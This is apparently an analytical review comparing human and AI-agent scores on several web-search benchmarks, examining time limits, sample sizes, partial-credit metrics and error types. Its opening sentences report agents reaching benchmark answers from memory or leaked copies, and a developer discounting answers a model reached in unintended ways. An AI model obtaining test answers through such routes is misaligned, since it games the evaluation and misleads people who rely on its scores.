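Agents can also get answers from memory or from leaked copies of the benchmark, and developers have begun to correct for leaks. In a revised report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong because the model had reached them in unintended ways. This lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

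## K-BrowseComp and VeriWeb, with limits of 30 and 12 minutes

BrowseComp's trainers could search for about two hours before giving up. K-BrowseComp's participants had only 30 minutes per question and got 15% of the questions right. VeriWeb's participants had 12 minutes per task and completed none. With limits this short, it is hard to tell whether people could not find the answers or just ran out of time.

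### K-BrowseComp's two kinds of question

People wrote 300 of K-BrowseComp's questions and an AI system wrote the other 100. The human study used thirty of each.

Some of the human writers were authors of the study. The rest had answered a social media post and earned 100,000 won (about $60 to $70) for every 10 to 15 questions. One human-written question asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in a collection. The solver has to look up question 29 of a mock exam that Korean final-year students took in June 2018, identify the poet whose work it discusses, find that poet's tenth collection and check its table of contents. Each step leads to the next, whereas the clues in the song question describe the song independently. Writers had to supply roughly equal numbers of the two types.

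They could test drafts on AI models with web access, but could not use a model to write or reword them. All the evidence had to be text on public web pages, which ruled out PDFs, spreadsheets, images and anything behind a login.

Lee and colleagues estimate that writing a batch of 10 to 15 questions took about four hours, or 16 to 24 minutes per question. Participants had 30 minutes to answer each question, longer than a typical writer had spent on it, but they rarely managed to answer in that time.

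Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced the machine-written questions, working from difficult examples and targeting known weaknesses of web agents, such as reading the wrong field on a page or losing track of a condition. Lee and colleagues rejected a question if a direct search found the answer, or if either of two AI models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, could solve it. They kept 100 of the 268 questions. One asks for the size of a PDF attached to a record on the website of KOPRI, South Korea's polar research institute. An agent reached the right part of the site but gave the size of a different file, 1.56 MB instead of 698.85 kB.

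### The thirty-minute test

The four participants could use any conventional search engine and any public web page, but no AI assistants. They answered 9 of the 60 questions correctly and 7 incorrectly, and left 44 unanswered. GPT-5.5 had already attempted the same questions.

| Solver | Human-written (30) | Machine-written (30) | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 (3.3%) | 8 (26.7%) | 9 (15.0%) |
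| GPT-5.5 | 15 (50.0%) | 11 (36.7%) | 26 (43.3%) |

People did much better on the machine-written questions, probably because those had been selected to be hard for AI models rather than for people. The combined human score of 15% is therefore a poor summary, since the sample contains equal numbers of the two kinds but the benchmark has three human-written questions for every machine-written one. Weighted in that proportion, people would score about 9% and GPT-5.5 about 47%. Lee and colleagues don't pool the models' scores on the full benchmark, and the human scores are also easier to interpret separately.

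The machine-written questions also show why people and agents need to answer the same items. On the thirty questions that both answered, GPT-5.5 got 11 right and people got 8. The model's score on all hundred questions was 26%, almost the same as people's score on their thirty, so comparing those two figures would hide the model's lead.

Only 9 (56%) of the 16 submitted answers were correct, compared with 86% for BrowseComp's trainers. Time pressure may explain some of the difference, because a participant who finds a plausible candidate in the last few minutes can't check it properly. Guessing also carried no penalty, because a wrong answer scored the same as a blank.

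Guessing carried no penalty, so the 44 blanks suggest that people usually had no candidate when time ran out. They may still have been close to the answer. Someone going through albums one at a time has nothing to submit until the right song turns up, which might happen in minute 35 or after three days. All 44 attempts ran to the deadline, so the results don't show how close each one was.

Tiredness may also have lowered the score. The participants spent 22 hours on unsuccessful searches, an average of five and a half hours each, on top of the time they spent on questions they answered.

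Lee and colleagues treat the result as a measure of how hard the answers are to find within a time limit. They note that a low human score doesn't cast doubt on the reference answers, because they had checked each one separately against public evidence. They also think thirty questions of each kind are too few to show which kind is harder for people.

### Ten searches for the agent

GPT-5.5 had no thirty-minute limit but could make at most ten searches per question, the default in the evaluation software from the search company Perplexity. People could search as often as they liked, and half an hour is enough time for many more than ten searches.

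Lee and colleagues argue that this ten-search limit did not cause the models' low scores, because most models used more searches when they failed than when they succeeded. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 9.30 searches on the questions it got wrong and 7.08 on those it got right. But the same pattern would appear if the limit was stopping models that needed more searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 9.80 searches on the questions it got wrong, so it must have used all ten on at least four in five of them.

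The records of individual runs are better evidence for their view. One task was to name a K-pop group that meets several conditions, including one about its album releases. The model searched for each clue separately and never combined the results into one list of candidates. It answered Winner, which fails the album condition, when the correct answer was Ladies' Code. More searches might not have helped, because the model had stopped checking its candidate against the clues.

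The direct way to find out whether a limit is lowering scores is to raise it. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tasks for other AI models, low scores could have meant either that agents were incapable or that 45 minutes was too short. *AutoDataBench* therefore reran one model with 180 minutes, and its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. An equivalent test for K-BrowseComp would give GPT-5.5 forty searches and people two hours.

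Without such a test, 43% is probably a low estimate of what GPT-5.5 can do on these questions, which strengthens the conclusion that it beats people who have half an hour. We still can't tell from this whether it would beat people who have an afternoon.

### VeriWeb's twelve-minute test

VeriWeb first assumed that human performance was close to 100%, and later added a timed test. Five new annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree, attempted fifty tasks with a limit of twelve minutes per task.

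The new annotators cost $20 per task, or $100 an hour. The original annotations cost $50 each for one to two hours' work, or $25 to $50 an hour. Some of this money may have gone to a data-labelling company rather than to the workers, but low pay is unlikely to explain the poor results.

Nobody completed a task in full, so the team reported completion rates, which give credit for partly correct answers. The team compared people with twenty combinations of AI model and agent type. Deep research agents are ready-made products that search and write up their findings. Search engine agents are models with a simple search tool, while browser agents also click and scroll through pages. In multi-agent systems, several agents work together. The table shows the average completion rate for each type, in percent.

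| Solver | Time per task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 min limit | 47.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Deep research agents (4) | about 12 min | 78.8 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Search engine agents (2) | about 4 min | 63.0 | 50.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Browser agents (10) | about 10 min | 41.6 | 30.5 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Multi-agent systems (4) | about 40 min | 36.5 | 24.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

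The averages combine very different scores. On Level 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93% as a deep research agent but 40% as a browser agent.

The difficulty levels are based on how well agents had done on the tasks. At least one agent had fully solved each Level 1 task, while agents had made essentially no progress on Level 5, so the agents' scores had to fall from level to level. The method did not force human scores to fall too, so their drop from 47% to 1% suggests that people and agents find many of the same tasks hard.

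Grouping tasks this way also distorts the comparison within each level. A task is in Level 1 because an agent did well on it, which exaggerates the agents' lead there. Agents did badly on the tasks in Levels 3 and 4, where people scored slightly higher than the average for every agent type.

The average over all fifty tasks is more informative. People scored 21.8%, lower than nine of the twenty agents, equal to one and higher than ten. The sample has ten tasks from each level regardless of each level's share of the benchmark, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the averages much, since at least ten of the agents scored within six percentage points of their result on all 302 tasks.

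The five annotators thus did about as well in twelve minutes as a typical agent of 2025, although they completed no task in full. The agents rarely did so either, and none completed more than 15% of the whole benchmark. Newer agents would probably do better.

### Whether people should get only as long as the agent

Matching the human time limit to the agents' run time, as VeriWeb does, has a practical justification. Someone deciding whether to research a question or hand it to an agent will want to know what each could deliver in the same time. Comparing people who have two hours with an agent that stops after twelve minutes would favour the people, and a two-hour limit would be no less arbitrary.

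A short limit can also measure speed, which is a useful skill in itself. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data science agents, sets limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes because producing a quick first result and improving it over time are different capabilities. People also vary in how well they do each. A reporter whose deadline is 15 minutes away needs someone who can find a usable answer fast, even if a slower colleague would eventually find a better one.

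But a limit based on the agent's speed can measure how fast people read more than whether they can find the answer. One VeriWeb task is to find which of a group of Hong Kong banks had the largest improvement in its net interest margin, roughly what a bank earns on loans minus what it pays for deposits, between 2022 and 2023. The recorded solution collects twenty figures, the margins of ten banks for both years. In twelve minutes, a participant would have 36 seconds for each figure and no time for the other required details, such as the winning bank's asset growth and the name of its chair.

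A person can know where these figures are, open the right annual reports and still run out of time. Software can extract the text of a long report almost at once. If people fail for this reason, the result mainly confirms the already known fact that they read more slowly than computers.

Reading speed and search ability aren't entirely separate. Going through a year of Korean albums also takes a lot of fast reading, and part of being good at search is finding shortcuts that avoid most of the reading. But the bank task has few shortcuts, because the solver needs all the margins to know which one improved most. A short time limit is least informative about search ability on tasks like this, which mostly involve collecting data.

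An agent's run time is also an unstable basis for a human time limit because it depends on more than the agent's skill. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tools accounted for 54% to 73% of the elapsed time for agents that write and run code. The split may differ for web agents, but they also wait for search results and pages to load. If faster servers cut an agent's run time from twelve minutes to six, a limit based on it would give the same people half as long on the same tasks, and their scores would fall.

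VeriWeb gave people twelve minutes, while its search engine agents took about four and its multi-agent systems about forty. The limit therefore matched the elapsed time of only the other two of its four agent types. Forty minutes would perhaps have been long enough for people to complete some of the easier tasks.

A fair test can match other conditions without requiring people to work as fast as the software. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an AI system builds another AI agent for a simulated business user. Two people also attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could question the same simulated user, work in the same development environment and use an AI coding assistant, and their work went through the same evaluation. The AI system scored below the better of the two people on most tasks. Building software is a different job from web search, so this result doesn't predict how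 VeriWeb's annotators would do with four hours.

Matching the human time limit to the agent's is reasonable for comparing how much each can do in twelve minutes, but it is a poor basis for claims about whether people can do the tasks at all. *VeriWeb* interprets its result roughly as a case in which agents can beat people who are short of time. A ranking at one time limit also may not hold at another. In *AutoDataBench*, even the order of the model's scores on three sets of tasks changed when the model had 180 minutes instead of 45.

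A better design would give people a longer limit and record when they submit each answer. One study could then report the human score after 12 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours. The early scores might be slightly low, because people who know they have two hours will plan their search more patiently than people given 12 minutes.

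## HyperBrowseComp and MERRIN, with evidence in video, images and local languages

K-BrowseComp allowed only text on public web pages as evidence, but much of what people look for online is in videos, photographs, scanned books and maps. Three benchmarks from 2026 include these sources. People answered between half and about 70% of the questions, far more than on BrowseComp or K-BrowseComp, and clearly beat the agents of the time on two of the three benchmarks.

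### From a truck game to a bank's report

*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) presents 423 questions that native or near-native speakers wrote in 13 languages. About 64% require evidence other than plain text. Videos are a source for 39% of the questions, images for 18%, and PDFs, books and scans for 30%.

One German question starts from a video about version 1.58 of the truck-driving game Euro Truck Simulator 2. A YouTuber drives through a city that the developers have redrawn and remarks that they put a 30 speed-limit sign on the correct pole but got the pavement wrong, because the real one is cobbled. On the real street, there is a bank a few metres back on the left. The solver has to find which of the bank's continuing operations had the second-highest operating profit, according to its remuneration report for 2010. The answer is "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank".

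The question doesn't name the video, the city, the street or the bank. A solver has to find videos about that update, watch them or search their captions for the remark about the sign, and work out which real street the scene copies. Street-level photographs on a map site can then show what is a few metres back on the left. Finding the report and reading the profits is then ordinary web research. Checking a proposed answer also takes longer than for the Korean song, because the checker has to confirm the video and the street as well as the figures.

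Question validators could ask for "fingerprints" to guard against second valid answers. A fingerprint is a detail that confirms a source without helping anyone find it, such as a book containing exactly 13 illustrations of cats. The seven repetitions of 괜찮아 in the Korean song work in much the same way.

The writers also discussed their questions in groups and made them harder as they learned where current models failed. Aji and colleagues then removed some questions that models could answer without web access. As with BEARCUBS, both steps were meant to make the questions hard for models rather than for people, which probably makes people look somewhat better by comparison.

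### Thirty questions in three languages

Aji and colleagues tested native speakers on 30 questions, ten drawn at random in each of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The speakers could use the web but not AI assistance, and could give up after an hour. They answered 15 questions correctly and 11 incorrectly, and gave up on the other four. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model on the full benchmark, got 13 of the same 30 right.

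People and the model solved similar numbers of questions, but often different ones. Both solved the same eight questions, and the rest of the table can be calculated from that overlap and the totals.

| | Gemini 3.7 Flash correct | Gemini 3.7 Flash not correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People correct | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| People not correct | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 30 |

Only the 12 questions that one side solved and the other didn't can show who is better. People solved seven of them and the model solved five. If people and the model were equally good, each of the 12 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 77% of the time (2 × 1,586/4,096).

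The sample is too small to rank them. With 12 such questions, one side would have to win at least ten for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If people really were seven percentage points better, as the raw scores suggest, a study would need roughly 700 questions to have a good chance of detecting the difference, more than the whole benchmark contains.

The overlap is also close to what chance would produce. People solved eight of the 13 questions the model solved, and they would have solved about 6.5 if a question's difficulty for people were unrelated to its difficulty for the model. This supports Aji and colleagues' observation that what is hard for the model isn't necessarily hard for people, although thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate connection.

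Between them, people and the model solved 20 of the 30 questions. A person and the model working as a team would get all 20 only if they always recognised the right answer when they disagreed. The result also doesn't show that a person gains more from working with the model than with another person, because two people who each had an independent 50% chance on every question would solve 22 or 23 between them.

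The results by language are based on ten questions each:

| Language | People | Gemini 3.7 Flash, same questions | Gemini 3.7 Flash, all questions in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 23% of 39 |
| Thai | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 21% of 39 |
| Vietnamese | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 60% of 25 |

The difference between three and six out of ten could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that Thai questions are harder for people. The participants were all undergraduates at the top of their class who had scored above 90% on a screening exam, but their fields also differed, with the Thai speakers studying computer science and the others business. The description would fit a single student per language, in which case the Thai score may depend more on that student than on the questions.

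Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 32% on the full benchmark but 43% on the thirty questions, partly because a third of those were in Vietnamese, its best language. Only the 43% is comparable with the human score of 50%.

HyperBrowseComp's participants usually found something that looked like an answer, but only 58% of the answers they submitted were correct. The figure for BrowseComp's trainers was 86%, though they gave up far more often. Aji and colleagues don't classify the 11 wrong answers, so it's unclear whether participants used the wrong source or misread the right one.

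### MERRIN's near misses

*MERRIN* does classify its participants' mistakes, most of which were small. The benchmark has 162 questions that need at least one piece of evidence from an image, video, chart or other non-text source, but don't mention that source. For instance, its guidelines suggest asking in which year Safari overtook Internet Explorer in global market share "according to StatCounter data", rather than referring to a chart, so that the solver has to realise a chart is needed. To make sure that text alone wasn't enough, the question writers tried to answer parts of each question by text search, even when they already knew the answer.

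Five undergraduates answered a random sample of fifty questions using ordinary Google searches. They could not use AI tools, including Google's own AI summaries, and they kept every tab open so they could list what they had consulted. They scored 71.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.9% with its built-in search and 40.1% in a multimodal set-up with extra tools for reading web pages and watching YouTube videos.

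The human score comes from a random sample of 50 questions, while the models' scores seem to cover all 162. The human percentage fits 35 correct answers out of 49, so one question seems to be missing. The models' percentages fit 50 and 65 correct answers out of 162. The sample could be easier than the rest, but that would rarely shift the multimodal agent's score by more than about 11 points. The human score has a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction. Neither explains a gap of 31 points, so people very probably beat this agent.

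One reason to discount the gap slightly is that the writers tested their questions on ChatGPT with web browsing and revised or removed those it consistently got right.

*MERRIN* also reports how many answers were correct within five minutes, treating anything slower as wrong:

| Solver | Correct within 5 minutes | Correct without the cut-off | Share of correct answers that took longer |
|---|---|---|---|
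| People | 59.2% | 71.4% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, built-in search | 29.6% | 30.9% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, multimodal set-up | 34.0% | 40.1% | 15% |

People gained 12 percentage points after the first five minutes, compared with six for the multimodal agent and about one for built-in search. *MERRIN* concludes from this that people make good use of extra time while agents struggle to. The last column, calculated from the other two, makes that conclusion look weaker. Answers that took more than five minutes made up about the same share of correct answers for people and for the multimodal agent, so people gained more points after five minutes largely because they got more questions right overall.

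The human gain is also only six questions. The cut-off was applied to the results afterwards, so nobody was actually given extra time. To tell who uses time better, one would need to know how many searches were still running at five minutes and what share of those eventually succeeded.

The 14 human misses fall into four groups. Judging by the published percentages, six were wrong counts, four took the wrong detail from the right source, two were imprecise answers and two were other errors. The wrong counts were off by a small margin, such as one album cover or one second of video. One imprecise answer was "conservation law" instead of "conservation of charge".

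So the participant was on the right track in about 12 of the 14 misses. In most of K-BrowseComp's misses, by contrast, the participant had no candidate answer when time ran out. A second person could have fixed many of MERRIN's errors in a minute or two, for example by counting the album covers again, but would have had to restart the search for the Korean song.

When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the correct pages, videos and images directly, its score rose only from 40.1% to 47.7%. People scored far higher even though they had to find the sources themselves, so most of their advantage on these questions must come from getting the right detail out of a source once they have it.

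*MERRIN* also presents people as much better than the multimodal agent at choosing sources. On average, people made 2.9 searches per question and the agent made 9.1. Of the URLs people recorded, 38.1% were among the reference sources, compared with 1.8% for the agent. Only the search counts are a fair comparison. People listed the tabs they had opened, about three per question, whereas the agent's 1.8% appears to cover all the URLs it encountered, about 64 per question, although it opened only three or four pages. People would also have a very low percentage if they had to list every result on a Google page.

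### BrowseComp-V³, with thirty minutes per question

A larger human study had similar results. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) has 300 questions, each with one or more images, and the evidence is spread across text and images on public web pages. Participants with PhD-level expertise worked alone with an ordinary browser. They had up to thirty minutes per question and could stop if they hadn't reached a reliable conclusion by then.

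People solved 68.0% of the questions in BrowseComp-V³, while the best AI system, GPT-5.2 Thinking, solved 39.1%. The human scores for the five subject areas are consistent with about 204 correct answers out of 300, so people apparently attempted all the questions. This gives the human score a margin of error of about five percentage points, much smaller than MERRIN's or HyperBrowseComp's. However, *BrowseComp-V³* doesn't state how many people took part, and a few very good searchers could have raised the score.

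Half an hour, also K-BrowseComp's limit, is evidently enough for many searches that start from a picture and follow a chain of clues, though far too short for going through a year of albums.

The study also gave credit for intermediate steps. Experts had divided each question into sub-goals, and people reached 82.9% of them on average, compared with 66.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The agent was closer to people on individual steps than on whole questions, as one would expect if failing a single step makes the final answer wrong.

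Human success fell sharply as the number of steps grew, while the models' scores fell more gradually. *BrowseComp-V³* suggests that the models cope with long searches by drawing on facts they remember from training. This may be part of the explanation, but two simpler ones are that longer searches are more likely to hit the thirty-minute limit, and that a model's score can't drop much if it already solves few of the short questions.

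In the same analysis, people struggled most with searching through text, which *BrowseComp-V³* attributes to limited attention and the strain of reading so much, while models struggled most with combining text and images. Across benchmarks, people likewise did worst relative to agents on BrowseComp and K-BrowseComp, where the evidence is mostly or entirely text.

Agents have since narrowed the gap. *Search-RSI* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52.1% on BrowseComp-V³ in an agentic set-up. That is still 16 points below the human score, although here too the builders used strong models to filter out easy questions.

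### What native speakers know

Besides being able to read the page, a native speaker who grew up in Indonesia, for example, may know which television programme a vague clue refers to, what people call it in everyday speech, and which website would have a recording. HyperBrowseComp's question writers aimed for questions of this kind, in which a solver needs the language to find or navigate the sources.

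But the human results don't show that this gives people a clear advantage over agents. On ten questions in each language, people did better than Gemini 3.7 Flash in Indonesian, slightly worse in Vietnamese and equally well in Thai. In K-BrowseComp, GPT-5.5 did far better than people. Lee and colleagues note that finding the route to an answer can take a lot of searching even for native speakers. Some of that work, such as checking hundreds of albums, is no quicker for someone who knows Korean well.

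A language's rarity online also does not seem to be the main reason the models fail. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 42% of HyperBrowseComp's Uzbek questions right but only 13% of the German ones, although there is far more German text on the web. Aji and colleagues warn that the questions may differ in difficulty between languages, which is likely when different people write each set.

None of these studies compared native speakers with equally skilled searchers using a translation tool on the same Indonesian questions. That comparison would directly test how much knowing the language and having local knowledge help.

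### Watching videos and using maps

The evidence for a human advantage is stronger with video and images. Most people who use the web have spent years skipping through videos and looking around on street maps. Someone watching the truck video can skip ahead until the streets look right, and can recognise a bank from its sign without already knowing its name.

Of the material people consulted in MERRIN, 53% was text, 28% was video and 19% was images. For the multimodal agent, 87% was text and about 4% was video, even though it had a tool for watching videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro with built-in search could not process video. Adding a video tool raised its score from 29.0% to 37.5%, so part of the human lead over it came from its lacking one.

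MERRIN's multimodal agent passed videos to another model, Gemini 3 Flash, for processing. An agent that works this way has to specify what to look for in a video, while a person watching it may notice something useful that they weren't looking for.

HyperBrowseComp compared people with a Gemini set-up that had web search but no separate tools for opening pages, analysing video or moving around a map. Gemini answered 44% of the questions that needed only ordinary web pages, 32% of those with video, and 17% of those with maps or with images. A multi-agent system with video and image tools scored lower overall, partly because many of its runs failed. The study doesn't report human scores by type of evidence, so it's unclear whether the seven questions that only people solved were the ones with videos and maps.

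Newer agents can do well when the video is supplied. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents in *GroundedVDR* on 100 questions that each require a supplied video and further research on the web. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 76% correctly. With its built-in search, the same model correctly answered only 19% of the HyperBrowseComp questions with video evidence, where it first had to find the recording.

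The two sets of questions and the tools differ, so finding the video can't explain the whole gap. But it is probably a large part of the difficulty. The German question, for example, depends on one remark in one of many videos about the same game. MERRIN's test with the correct sources suggested instead that agents struggle mostly to use what they have already found. The results may differ because that test used Gemini 3.1 Pro and newer models are better at watching video, or because MERRIN requires finer detail, such as an exact count of album covers.

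The 76% also needs some caution. When Liang and colleagues checked whether the agents could produce the web evidence behind their answers, no agent found all of it for more than 8% of the questions. A correct answer without complete evidence isn't necessarily a guess, but a user checking it would have to redo part of the research.

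## Mind2Web 2 and WideSearch, which require collecting many items

Someone looking for the Korean song can search for hours without getting any closer to the answer. Other tasks have an obvious method but take a long time to complete. One requires the date, name, country, city and venue of every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025. Lists of her tours are easy to find, but the complete answer has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 facts.

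The concert task comes from *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. The paper distinguishes the "I can't find it" problem, which BrowseComp tests, from jobs that a person could do but that are overwhelmingly large. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter tasks of a similar kind, such as putting together a furniture shopping list that meets several conditions.

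A solver can take many wrong turns in a single-answer puzzle and still succeed, because only the final answer counts, whereas every mistake made in compiling a list stays in the answer. If one concert is missing, the solver cannot tell from the other 532. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) combines the two difficulties, since solvers must work out what to collect before collecting it, and agents completed only 2.39% of its tasks on average.

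### Partial completion and full success

Mind2Web 2 has 130 tasks. Each has an AI judge written for it, which scores answers by checking whether they meet the task's conditions and whether the web pages they cite support them.

One task is to find five pieces of white IKEA furniture with a total price inside a given range. The judge checks each piece separately, and a desk earns credit only if it comes from IKEA, is white and has the right price. If only the bed frame and the desk pass, the answer scores 2/5, or 0.4. Partial completion is the average of these scores over all tasks. Full success is the share of tasks with a score of 1, so this answer counts as a failure.

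Some conditions are essential, and an answer that fails one scores zero. For example, a shopping list that exceeds the budget gets no credit even if all five pieces are right. On a task with a $600 limit, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, proposed a list costing $1,277.97.

Partial completion is stricter than the share of correct facts, since a brown IKEA desk with the right price earns nothing. Other benchmarks give partial credit differently, so partial scores are not comparable across benchmarks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) defines three partial scores for the same answer. Suppose a task has two parts, one with two checks and one with eight, and an agent passes all but one of the eight. The agent scores 50% if only complete parts count, 94% if each part earns credit in proportion, and 90% if every check has equal weight.

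### Seven people and thirty tasks

In the human study, published in June 2025, seven people worked on 30 randomly chosen tasks. Each task had three people working on it separately, for 90 attempts in total. All seven had first passed two trial tasks and received feedback on them from the team.

Participants could use a browser but no AI tools, and had to link each piece of information to a source. They could give up after 30 minutes if they still had no clear path to the answer, and after an hour in any case. On average they took 18 minutes and visited 110 pages on eight websites, or about one page every ten seconds, so they must have skimmed most of them. The time per task ranged from 8 to 44 minutes, so the one-hour rule can rarely have mattered.

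| Solver | Tasks | Partial completion | Full success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 18.4 min |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 120 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 8.4 min |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 120 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 5.7 min |
| OpenAI Operator | 120 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 9.7 min |
| ChatGPT Search | 120 | 0.26 | 0.06 | under 1 min |

Gou and colleagues summarise the result as OpenAI Deep Research reaching 50–70% of human performance in half the time. The two ends of that range come from different metrics. The agent achieved 68% of the human score on partial completion (0.54 / 0.79) and 52% on full success (0.28 / 0.54). It took 46% as long as people did.

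Most of the uncertainty comes from how few tasks people attempted. The agents were scored on all 120 tasks in the private test set, but people attempted only a random 30 of them. With a different 30, the human success rate could easily have been ten percentage points higher or lower, which would put the agent's success rate at anywhere from 44% to 64% of the human rate. The 0.07 in the published human figure of 0.54 ± 0.07 measures how much results varied between attempts at the same tasks, so it doesn't include this uncertainty.

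The agents had also answered these thirty tasks as part of the 120, so reporting their scores on the matched items would have removed most of the doubt without further testing. Still, the 26-point gap in full success is probably too large for an easy sample to explain.

The team's task selection also raised the human score slightly. At least two experts had to work through each task before it entered the benchmark, and the team revised or rejected infeasible tasks. This resembles GAIA's validation, although the 0.54 comes from new participants rather than the validators. At least one of the three people succeeded on 83% of the tasks, so few were beyond what a person could do.

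All the agents' answers date from April to June 2025, so the comparison isn't a current ranking.

### What people overlooked

Gou and colleagues had annotators label the errors in one randomly chosen answer per task from people and from five agents. People's answers left nothing out and included no invented web addresses. Their most common error was breaking a condition stated in the task.

One task required two large datasets released by research groups at US universities. One participant listed a dataset from a laboratory at the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, despite writing the university's name in a note. Another participant found the right Pritzker Prize winner, the architect Liu Jiakun, but misspelled his surname as "Lia". In a third task, which involved finding news articles that met several detailed conditions, every participant overlooked something and failed, while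 most of the agents read the conditions correctly and did better.

OpenAI Deep Research broke stated conditions less often than people did. But 23% of its answers contained a bad link or a claim that the linked page didn't support, and for the other four agents the figure was at least 50%. These errors are harder for a user to notice than a broken condition, such as a Canadian university on a list of American ones. Most agents also did worse on tasks whose answers change over time, such as hotel availability, but people had no particular trouble with them.

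Gou and colleagues attribute the human mistakes to fatigue and limited working memory. This is plausible for someone who has read many web pages, but the study didn't test it by comparing errors early and late in a session. Some of the mistakes have other likely causes, such as gaps in knowledge. The participant who chose the Waterloo dataset may have believed that Waterloo was in the United States.

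A check on the AI judge provides better evidence that people make mistakes on repetitive work. A person who knew the tasks well redid 720 of the judge's yes-or-no decisions by hand and disagreed with it on 35. On review, 27 of those 35 were the person's own errors, an error rate of about 4% on decisions that required no searching, since the answer and its sources were already there. An average Mind2Web 2 task involves 34 such decisions. Someone who made independent errors at that rate would get all 34 right only about 27% of the time.

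### One person against a thousand cells

WideSearch has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and they are far longer. Each answer is a table, with an average of 939 cells in English and 2,001 in Chinese. Wong and colleagues discarded any task that took an annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages, which removed the tasks people would have found easiest.

Ten new people then each did two randomly chosen tasks, for a total of ten tasks in each language. They had no time limit and could use any tool, including AI assistants. No other human study described so far gave its participants this much freedom. The result is therefore a baseline for people with optional AI help, although it isn't clear how much of that help they used.

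They produced a completely correct table for four of the 20 tasks. Wong and colleagues also score rows and cells with F1, which combines the share of submitted entries that are right with the share of required entries that the solver found. F1 runs from 0 to 100.

| Solver | Tasks | Whole table correct | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | 20% | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Best single agent | 200 | 4.5% | 34.0 | 57.9 |
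| Best multi-agent system | 200 | 5.1% | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| Best commercial assistant | 200 | 4.3% | 36.6 | 59.1 |

The agent rows give the best score in each column, so the scores in a row sometimes come from different models. OpenAI's o3 completed the most tables, both alone and in a multi-agent system, but Claude Sonnet 4 filled in more cells correctly.

On WideSearch, the best multi-agent system reached about 75% of the human score on cells, 56% on rows and a quarter on whole tables. On Mind2Web 2, the percentage also fell on the stricter score, but by less, from 68% for partial completion to 52% for full success. An agent's performance as a percentage of human performance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score was used. In percentage points, the WideSearch gap is smaller on the stricter score, at 15 points for whole tables compared with 31 for rows, because neither humans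 nor agents got many tables completely right.

Four successes out of 20 are consistent with a true human success rate from about 6% to 44%. If the true rate were 5%, the same as the best agent's, four or more successes would occur less than 2% of the time. So people working alone very probably did better than these agents, but their fourfold lead is a rough estimate. In the version of the study that Wong and colleagues published in 2026, the best system completed 7% of the tables.

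Agents and people seem to fall short for different reasons. In a separate study of 100 tasks, people averaged 44 web pages and over two hours per task. Working alone, o3 made 13 searches and opened about six pages. When asked for the recent growth rates of every country in sub-Saharan Africa, Gemini 2.5 Pro made one broad search, found mostly figures for the whole region, and reported that it couldn't get the data. A person would probably have looked up each country separately. The agents' tables were accordingly weaker on completeness than on accuracy.

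In the multi-agent systems, a main agent divides the task among several sub-agents that search at the same time. This raised the row score for all seven models tested by two to seven points. It made little difference to the number of perfect tables, and one model completed slightly fewer.

### Several people checking one another

Wong and colleagues also write that several people who check one another's work can reach a success rate near 100%, given enough time. Such a group would be the natural human counterpart to a multi-agent system, but they report no separate test of one. The claim appears to be based on how annotators made the answer key, through several rounds of searching and correction. If so, the near-100% figure, like VeriWeb's assumed human score, comes from comparing the reference answers with themselves.

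Checking by a second person would surely help. Two people are unlikely to mistype the same date, and a reviewer who opens the source will notice a wrong venue. Missing rows are harder to catch, because a reviewer who checks only the existing rows won't find a missing concert. The second person would have to build the list again independently. A proper test would give some of the same tasks to new groups of three people and grade their joint tables against the answer key. No one has yet done this, so the measured human success rate on WideSearch remains 20%, for people working alone.

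### Why one wrong cell matters so much

Under the whole-table rule, a solver who gets 4,999 of 5,000 facts right fails, as does one who submits nothing. If each cell has an independent chance of being wrong, the chance of a perfect table is the accuracy per cell raised to the power of the number of cells. For a table of 1,000 cells, that chance is 37% with 99.9% accuracy per cell and about 1 in 23,000 with 99% accuracy.

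People in WideSearch's test completed four of their 20 tables perfectly, scoring 100 on cells for each. For the overall average to be 82.4, the other 16 must have averaged about 78. A typical failed table therefore had roughly a fifth of its cells wrong or missing, rather than just one, although a few tables may have been near misses.

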